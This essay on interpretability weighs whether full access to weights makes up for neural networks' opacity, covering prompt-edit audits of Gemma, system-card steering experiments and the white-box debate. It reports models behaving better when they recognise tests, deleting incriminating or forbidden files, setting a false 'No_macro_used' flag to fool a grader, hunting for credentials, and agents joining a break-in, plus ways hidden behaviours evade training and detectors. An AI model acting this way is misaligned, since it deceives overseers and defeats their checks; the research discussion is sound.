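An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, not counting the cost of running Gemma. Anyone who can send Gemma prompts can do it, without access to weights or activations. It doesn't require exact reproducibility, because the agent compares rates over 30 answers. It identifies what in the prompt caused the mistake, but doesn't show how the network got from the names to the wrong range.

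Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test tools that read activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs Claude could also consult an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder.

None of the tools helped Opus tell true claims about Gemma from false ones. Opus's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a false one. Across different settings tested on 1,294 claims, the tools changed this score by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, and no change was clearly different from zero. Investigators from OpenAI and Google also did no better with the tools. Claude Fable 5 adjusted the prompts and settings overnight, also without success.

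The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had an effect. This resembles the problem in *Pando*, where most tools showed what a model represented but not what it used. The CHIVE test didn't include gradient-based methods, which did best in *Pando*, so it doesn't show whether they would have helped.

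Reading activations gave no benefit here, while rerunning the model with changed prompts produced tested explanations. However, the comparison was unfair. Opus was not allowed to run the edit, because its result was the correct answer, and for the same reason it could not use steering or activation patching. The experiment therefore tested the benefit of reading internals without being able to change them.

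It also covered only behaviours that a prompt edit could explain. An investigator who can run the edit doesn't need to predict its result, so reading activations would matter most where no edit can answer the question. For example, an investigator may want to know whether a model that behaved well in a test would have behaved worse if it hadn't recognised the test. Making the prompt more realistic may help, but the model may still recognise the test.

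Karvonen and colleagues question one defence of tools that read activations, which is that they suggest explanations for investigators to test in other ways. They doubt that the tools are needed even for this. They described four behaviours from the original work on natural-language autoencoders to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. The behaviours included the Russian replies to English questions and the calculator result that Opus 4.6 ignored. For every behaviour, both models had the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, though the guesses alone don't show which cause is right.

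### Small networks that can be queried thoroughly

Queries alone work especially well on networks with few inputs. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks of up to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients, and planted a relationship in some of them. GPT-6 Astra, with a tool for running calculations, found the relationship in all 39 runs on the networks that had one, whether it could see only their predictions or also their weights.

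The same was true of a network trained on faulty records that undercounted deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. Astra needed to run calculations to read larger networks reliably. With only the text of the weights, it read networks of 353 weights well but became unreliable at 3,457. Repairing a network was the only task that required the weights, and Astra's repairs removed most of the bias but also changed predictions for other patients.

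In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), Liu and Yang next used models trained on records from a real stroke trial. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only queries. It also listed many other problems. Of those that could be checked, 60% failed a test specified in advance, mostly because the effects were real but small. A purpose-written script found every planted flaw, but its writers knew what kinds of flaw to look for.

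Astra could set the stroke models' 25 inputs to any values and get an exact number back, whereas a prompt can contain thousands of words in any order. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether queries could find a rare phrase that triggers bad behaviour in a language model.

### What developers have found inside their own models

Developers sometimes learn things from a model's internals that its outputs don't show. Some of the best evidence comes from system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests.

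In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something wrong, such as destroying evidence. The model never did, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended partly on recognising the tests.

To investigate this, Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from directions associated with being tested. They obtained one direction by taking the activations for a prompt about an AI undergoing testing and subtracting those for a prompt about an AI in conversation. Steering against some of the directions raised the rate of misconduct from zero to as much as 8 or 9%. Steering just as strongly along ten randomly chosen features produced no misconduct, so the increase wasn't simply the result of disturbing the model.

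In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With steering, it deleted them. Unstated recognition of the test may have influenced the original refusal.

The researchers acknowledged that the directions might have included something about ethics as well as tests, and that steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. The effect also varied between tests, and steering caused no misconduct in scenarios about financial crime. Even the highest rate of misconduct with steering was below the 11% that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 showed without it. But the experiment provided evidence about a question that the model's replies alone couldn't settle, and it needed white-box access to find the directions and easy intervention to test them.

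For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a verbalizer to describe the model's activations and looked for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. About 7.6% of the model's turns in automated tests showed some recognition, most of it unspoken, compared with about 0.3% of about 2,700 turns from ordinary use inside the company.

One training task prohibited macros. The model used them anyway and added a line to its script that set a variable called No_macro_used to True. The verbalizer described the model's activations in terms of a trick and a grader, though the model had written nothing about grading. The script alone showed that the line was false, but the activations provided evidence of its purpose. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected what the model did.

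Different tools can also give conflicting results. When the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, the verbalizer described worries about how the deletion would be graded, but a sparse autoencoder found only features related to breaking rules and none related to a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because its descriptions recurred over many tokens, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small. However, the task's instructions mentioned a reward, so the verbalizer could have inferred a grader from them.

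Steering experiments showed that reading a feature without testing it can mislead investigators. An early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse, although an investigator might expect it to make the search more likely. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but the model then did the task by ordinary means.

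Anthropic also found that steering the model towards calm, positive emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards frustration had the opposite effect. The researchers hadn't expected this, and the model's replies would have given them little reason to suspect it.

During training, the company used features to flag unusual transcripts for review. In one of them, the model searched a computer for files that described how its work would be scored. Such discoveries are useful, but measuring how much the features helped would require giving the same transcripts to a monitor that reads only the text.

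Anthropic had more trouble explaining why some kinds of misconduct became more common during training. The effects of individual features changed over training, so the researchers couldn't attribute the change in behaviour to particular features becoming more or less active. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for key phrases. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods for studying internals can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. In October 2026 OpenAI, which has full access to its own models, reported that it could not satisfactorily explain some of its agents' conduct.

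## The argument that access makes up for opacity

People who expect access to make up for opacity think that failures like OpenAI's will become rarer as research catches up. Their case has four premises, though most of them defend only some of these:

1. Evolved artifacts stayed opaque partly because people could not easily inspect, repeat and change them.
2. Trained networks remove those obstacles.
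3. Without the obstacles, people can learn what they need to know about a network.
4. They will learn it before they have to rely on the network.

Anyone can check the claims about past artifacts and present tools. Most of the dispute has been about what people will learn and how soon, and those claims are partly forecasts.

### Olah's six advantages

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah listed six reasons why studying artificial networks is easier than studying brains. He can record every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise or neuron fatigue. He knows the strength of every connection, while neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect. He can also disable or edit any part of the network. One group had edited a game-playing network so that it could no longer detect a particular enemy but kept its other skills.

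Image networks have a further advantage because they reuse the same weights across the image, so many of their neurons are copies of each other. Olah counted about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, against about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. A team can study a thousand neurons one by one. Language models also reuse their weights, at every token, but the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights still has 2.3 million neurons.

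Olah's list also includes feature visualization, in which researchers start with an image of random noise and keep adjusting it to make one neuron respond more strongly. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting the whole head, or just an eye or some fur. If the finished image shows only an eye, the neuron is probably an eye detector.

The last advantage is that everyone can study the same network. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses it, because the probe has to come out, the animal dies or the neuron changes. Olah and his colleagues all know which neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars. When someone at another institution tweeted a picture made with the network, Olah could tell by looking at it which neurons they had used. Researchers can therefore build on each other's findings without first checking whether their copies differ, as copies of Thompson's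 circuit did.

This advantage is weaker for large language models. Only a developer's staff and a few invited outsiders can study the strongest models, and developers keep replacing these models. Olah's findings about InceptionV1 will always be true of that network, but somebody has to test them again on any other.

Olah argued that researchers should exploit these advantages as much as they could, because neuroscience had advanced so slowly without them. He did not claim that the advantages would be enough.

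### What "white box" means

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), the researcher Nora Belrose contrasted training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot see which of a child's 86 billion neurons are firing or adjust any of the 100 trillion connections between them, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and sometimes the child does the opposite of what they wanted. Belrose called AIs "white boxes" because their developers can read and change everything inside them, and backpropagation shows which way to move each weight to improve the behaviour. She later added that running such an optimiser costs essentially nothing, and that she thought it sufficient for good-enough alignment, meaning AI that reliably tries to do what people want.

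Belrose and Quintin Pope developed this into an essay, *AI Is Easy to Control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of that risk, responded in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), where he said he had only skimmed the essay.

Soares granted that having the weights is a reason for hope, but he saw a huge gap between having them and understanding what the network does with them, and he thought research was closing it too slowly. He also expected that researchers who could see how a network works would find inefficiencies in its design and build more capable networks well before they knew enough to make any of them safe. And he thought the first theory of how an AI thinks would face its real test only when the AI became able to overpower people. Newton's mechanics had passed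 every test for two centuries and still failed at very high speeds, but physicists could try again after that failure, whereas people might not survive a similar failure with AI.

Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the white-box argument. Pope's claim was that an optimiser with access to a system's internals controls the system better than one without, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works. He said the argument had almost nothing to do with understanding networks.

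The three-neuron network described at the start supports Pope's argument, because one training step improved its output without anyone needing to know what neurons A and B stood for. But his argument gives little support to the claim that people will learn what they need to know. If he is right, they need to know much less than Soares supposes. Soares's objections apply directly to the four premises above, but not to Pope's argument.

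Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like a brain, was tired of the phrase by then. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he asked everyone to stop saying "white box" and "black box", since different fields use the terms differently, and proposed two statements that all sides could accept:

- If a language model answers "apple" and someone asks why it did not answer "banana", a satisfying explanation might take decades of work. Engineers could usually explain an aeroplane's odd behaviour far sooner.
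- Anyone who trains a language model can see all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on them. Nobody can do that with a mouse's brain.

Neither statement, Byrnes thought, should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic by itself.

### Can a network hide something from gradient descent?

Belrose also made the stronger claim that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, the plan would be part of the computation that backpropagation works through. Since the plan would do nothing to improve the AI's answers, training would almost certainly weaken it.

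Whether this is right depends on what happens during training. Suppose we add a fourth neuron, D, to the small network, with a weight of −1 on each input, and connect its output to C with a weight of 10. For inputs of 1 and 2, D's total is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. D then has no effect on the output, and every gradient involving D is exactly zero, so the training step doesn't change its weights. For inputs of −1 and −2, D's activation is 3, which adds 30 to the output. Gradient descent will not correct this effect unless some training example makes D's total positive.

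The example shows that a hidden behaviour can survive training, not that one is likely to appear. Belrose would reply that gradient descent favours simple solutions and that nothing would lead it to build D in the first place. Many developers also use a penalty that slowly shrinks all weights, which would gradually remove D. Byrnes was worried about a different sort of AI, one that keeps learning as it works, as people do. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily overwrite it, despite millions of other thoughts in that time.

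The measure that developers choose can also cause trouble. Scott Alexander gives an example in *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Suppose a network represents cats by the activations (0.8, 0, 0.35), and developers penalise it during training whenever its activations point that way. Representing cats still helps the network predict text about cats, so training can move the concept to, say, (0, 1, 0), which has no overlap with the old direction. The penalty then falls to zero while the network uses the concept as much as before. Gradient descent has reduced the penalty as designed, but the developers' cat detector no longer works.

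### The dispute since 2025

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to a Lawfare review, one of the core dangers they see is that AI systems are "grown, not crafted".

In their online supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite conclusion from Olah's comparison. They argue that biologists and neuroscientists know more about their subjects than anyone knows about the inside of an AI, even though biologists cannot read out the position of every atom in a cell and neuroscientists cannot record every neuron. They concede that biology and neuroscience are much older and have had far more funding, but they still take the contrast as a sign that networks are hard to understand.

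Yudkowsky and Soares set a high standard for understanding. Their example is Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, whose engineers could have explained the complete meaning of every number in it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability, the study of networks' internals, is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it would need to be for the big problems.

They are not hostile to the field, and once urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it. In 2024, Yudkowsky applauded a demonstration by the research group Transluce. A small Llama model had said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the activations that were strong as it answered were ones they had previously linked to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or a verse. When they suppressed those activations, the model gave the right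 answer. Yudkowsky's reservation was that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

Some advocates of the opposite view have been careless. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had worked out how the modular-addition network computes its answers, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. When pressed, a partner at the firm later conceded that the claim was not true.

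A better criticism comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own work the book's supporters consider dangerous. They say a reader would expect much more evidence from a book with that title. This is partly fair, because Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their figures are guesses, and a comparison with Deep Blue cannot show how much understanding is needed for safety.

Interpretability researchers have become less ambitious. Alexander describes them as optimistic in 2023, when sparse autoencoders seemed to pick out clean concepts, and gloomy by 2024 and 2025, when different teams got different features from the same model and a "God" feature turned out to respond to many kinds of vaguely awe-inspiring text. Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer whole models and now sees interpretability as one tool among several. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarised the new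 aim as catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other methods to fill the gaps.

### How much of the mystery was physics?

Much of Thompson and Layzell's difficulty was physical. The timer they never identified was missing from their logic diagram and from both of their copies of the circuit. A digital network has no such hidden parts. If the circuit had evolved inside a simulator, they could have recorded every voltage during a pulse and seen which one was slowly changing.

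The claim that poor access kept evolved artifacts opaque holds up well for the circuit Thompson and Layzell studied. Without the hidden physics, the circuit is a diagram of a few dozen cells that a patient engineer can follow. That makes it a weak precedent for large networks. A language model has no hidden physics, but it has billions of weights, so access removes the obstacle that stopped Thompson and Layzell and leaves the problem of size, which they didn't face.

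Enzymes fit the premise less well. Poor access slowed the chemists who studied HG3.17, but they still explained most of its improvement. They already knew about the active site, the reaction and the roles of many amino acids from other proteins, and researchers who study neural networks lack this kind of help.

Some people trained in neuroscience make a similar point about brains, which they find easier to understand than networks in one respect. The substantia nigra, for example, is in much the same place and has much the same function in different people, and even in different species, so what one laboratory learns about it carries over to other brains. In a trained network, a given function can be in any layer or spread across several, and retraining from a new random start may put it somewhere else.

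The objection is valid but limited. Defenders of networks can answer that the cortex has fewer fixed functions than the older parts of the brain. The objection also matters less for a single network than for a series of them. A released model's weights stay fixed, so investigators can map its anatomy and share the map, but they have no standard anatomy to start from when they study the next model.

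Some obstacles remain. Outsiders cannot inspect closed models, and an agent's run on a live website cannot be repeated exactly because the site changes. Belrose and Pope had counted on resetting an AI's memory between experiments. Byrnes pointed out that an AI that learns continually would be a slightly different system after reading the morning paper, so earlier results might no longer apply to it. Belrose replied that experiments could include such learning, by letting the AI learn in various settings and testing the result. That seems workable for small changes, but less reassuring for a system that learns on the job for years.

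### Shaping, explaining and bounding

Whether people can learn "what they need to know" depends on their aim, which may be to shape a system's behaviour, explain it, or bound it by showing that it will stay within some limit.

| Goal | In the three-neuron network after one training step | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | The output moved from 1 to 1.675, towards a target of 2 | Works well on requests like those in training |
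| Explaining | While A and B are positive, the output is 1.31 times the first input plus about 0.18 times the second | Partial explanations of particular behaviours |
| Bounding | For inputs between 0 and 2, the output never reaches 3 | No guarantee that covers every prompt |

Shaping a system takes the least understanding. People have evolved circuits and enzymes with no explanation of how they worked, and gradients make shaping far quicker. Belrose could cite the change from text predictors that were hard to control to helpful assistants, which developers made without knowing how either worked.

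In the discussion under Soares's post, one participant asked what evidence, short of near-perfect interpretability, would persuade sceptics that a model cares about people's wishes and does not merely understand them. He argued that GPT-4's helpfulness should count as some evidence, since we credit a stranger who helps us with some goodwill. Another participant suggested testing models in situations unlike their training. Soares's position was that an AI's motives could match what people want in training but no longer match it once the AI had new abilities and options.

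Later events have made helpfulness look like weaker evidence. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes how researchers' optimism about alignment faded after OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened even though OpenAI had full access to its agents' gradients, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in measuring the right thing. It does not refute Pope, since gradients can only improve what developers measure.

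Access should help most with explanation, but the record there is uneven. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes data that any neuroscientist would envy, but says the data do not amount to an explanation or let anyone predict how a model will answer a new prompt. The microprocessor study had found much the same with a chip. In AuditBench and CHIVE, tools that read a model's internals added little on average to what investigators learned by questioning the model or editing its prompts.

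However, Byrnes's "decades of work" is too pessimistic for some questions. Tracing Gemma's mistake to the names "max" and "min" with CHIVE cost only a dollar or two. This gives one kind of explanation for why the network went wrong, but doesn't show how it did.

Yudkowsky and Soares put this in terms of levels of description. Quantum fields in a sense determine everything a car's gears will do, but they are the wrong level for explaining how a differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds. Weights and activations determine everything a network will do in the same sense, and they are the wrong level for most of the questions people ask.

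Bounding is a separate problem, and it doesn't always require an explanation. Thompson and Layzell could argue that their circuit was unlikely to misbehave after a long delay, though they never found its timer. The small network allows a stricter argument. With inputs between 0 and 2, neuron A cannot exceed 1.86 and neuron B cannot exceed 2.16, so the output cannot exceed

0.70 × 1.86 + 0.85 × 2.16 = 3.14

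Anyone with the weights can do this calculation without knowing what A and B represent. The true maximum is 2.99, because A is highest when the second input is 2 and B is highest when it is 0, so they cannot both peak at once. The calculated limit is 5% too high, which is harmless here, but if each of 80 layers added another 5%, the limit would be about 50 times too high and would rule out almost nothing. Somebody would also have to define a requirement such as "never helps anyone build a weapon" in terms of numerical outputs before this method could check it.

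Testing, which needs only black-box access, gives a looser limit. If a model passes a million tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 3,000 times daily, even assuming the requests resemble the tests.

Partial control of a network's internals does not make up for their opacity. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's representation of being tested, some kinds of misconduct became modestly more common. Alexander observes that nobody could tell whether the suppression had removed 1% of the model's awareness or all of it, so the new rate may not be the true one. Similarly, he points out that an employer whose hiring model has lost 90% of its ability to consider race could still lose a lawsuit over the remaining 10%.

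Monitoring is a more modest substitute for a guarantee. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a monitor has to be cheap, because one that doubled the cost of running Gemini would double the budget Google needs for it. Probes, which check activations for a particular concept such as deception, are cheap enough. He added that an alarm doesn't prove that a model has bad intentions, and that someone still has to find out what went wrong.

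### Understanding before reliance

Even if people can learn enough, they may learn it too late. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), accepts that nobody can stop AI's progress but thinks people can influence the order in which things are built. He wants interpretability to be ready before more powerful models arrive. Soares fears that even partial progress in interpretability would speed up the development of those models. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* also warns that successful work could make models more capable, and objects that most current work explains behaviour only after the fact.

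Soares strongly expected insight to make models more capable before it made them safe, but he gave no example of an interpretability finding that had led to a much more capable model. The premise can fail even without such a finding, because developers already make models more capable by means that require no insight into how they work, and people already rely on those models.

He and Yudkowsky guess at how long this might take. If understanding doubled every year from the start of 2025, a field that began with 1/50 of the understanding it needed would have all of it in the second half of 2030, and one that began with 1/5,000 would have it in 2037. The starting points and the doubling rate are made up. Using AIs to study other AIs might speed up progress, but developers can also use those AIs to build stronger models.

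Some people think that understanding doesn't have to come first. *Returning to ARC* (2026) puts the chance that existing techniques break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30%, so there is a good chance they last that long. If they do break down, people will need another way to build aligned AI, and even a very successful effort to gain time would probably add months or years, not decades.
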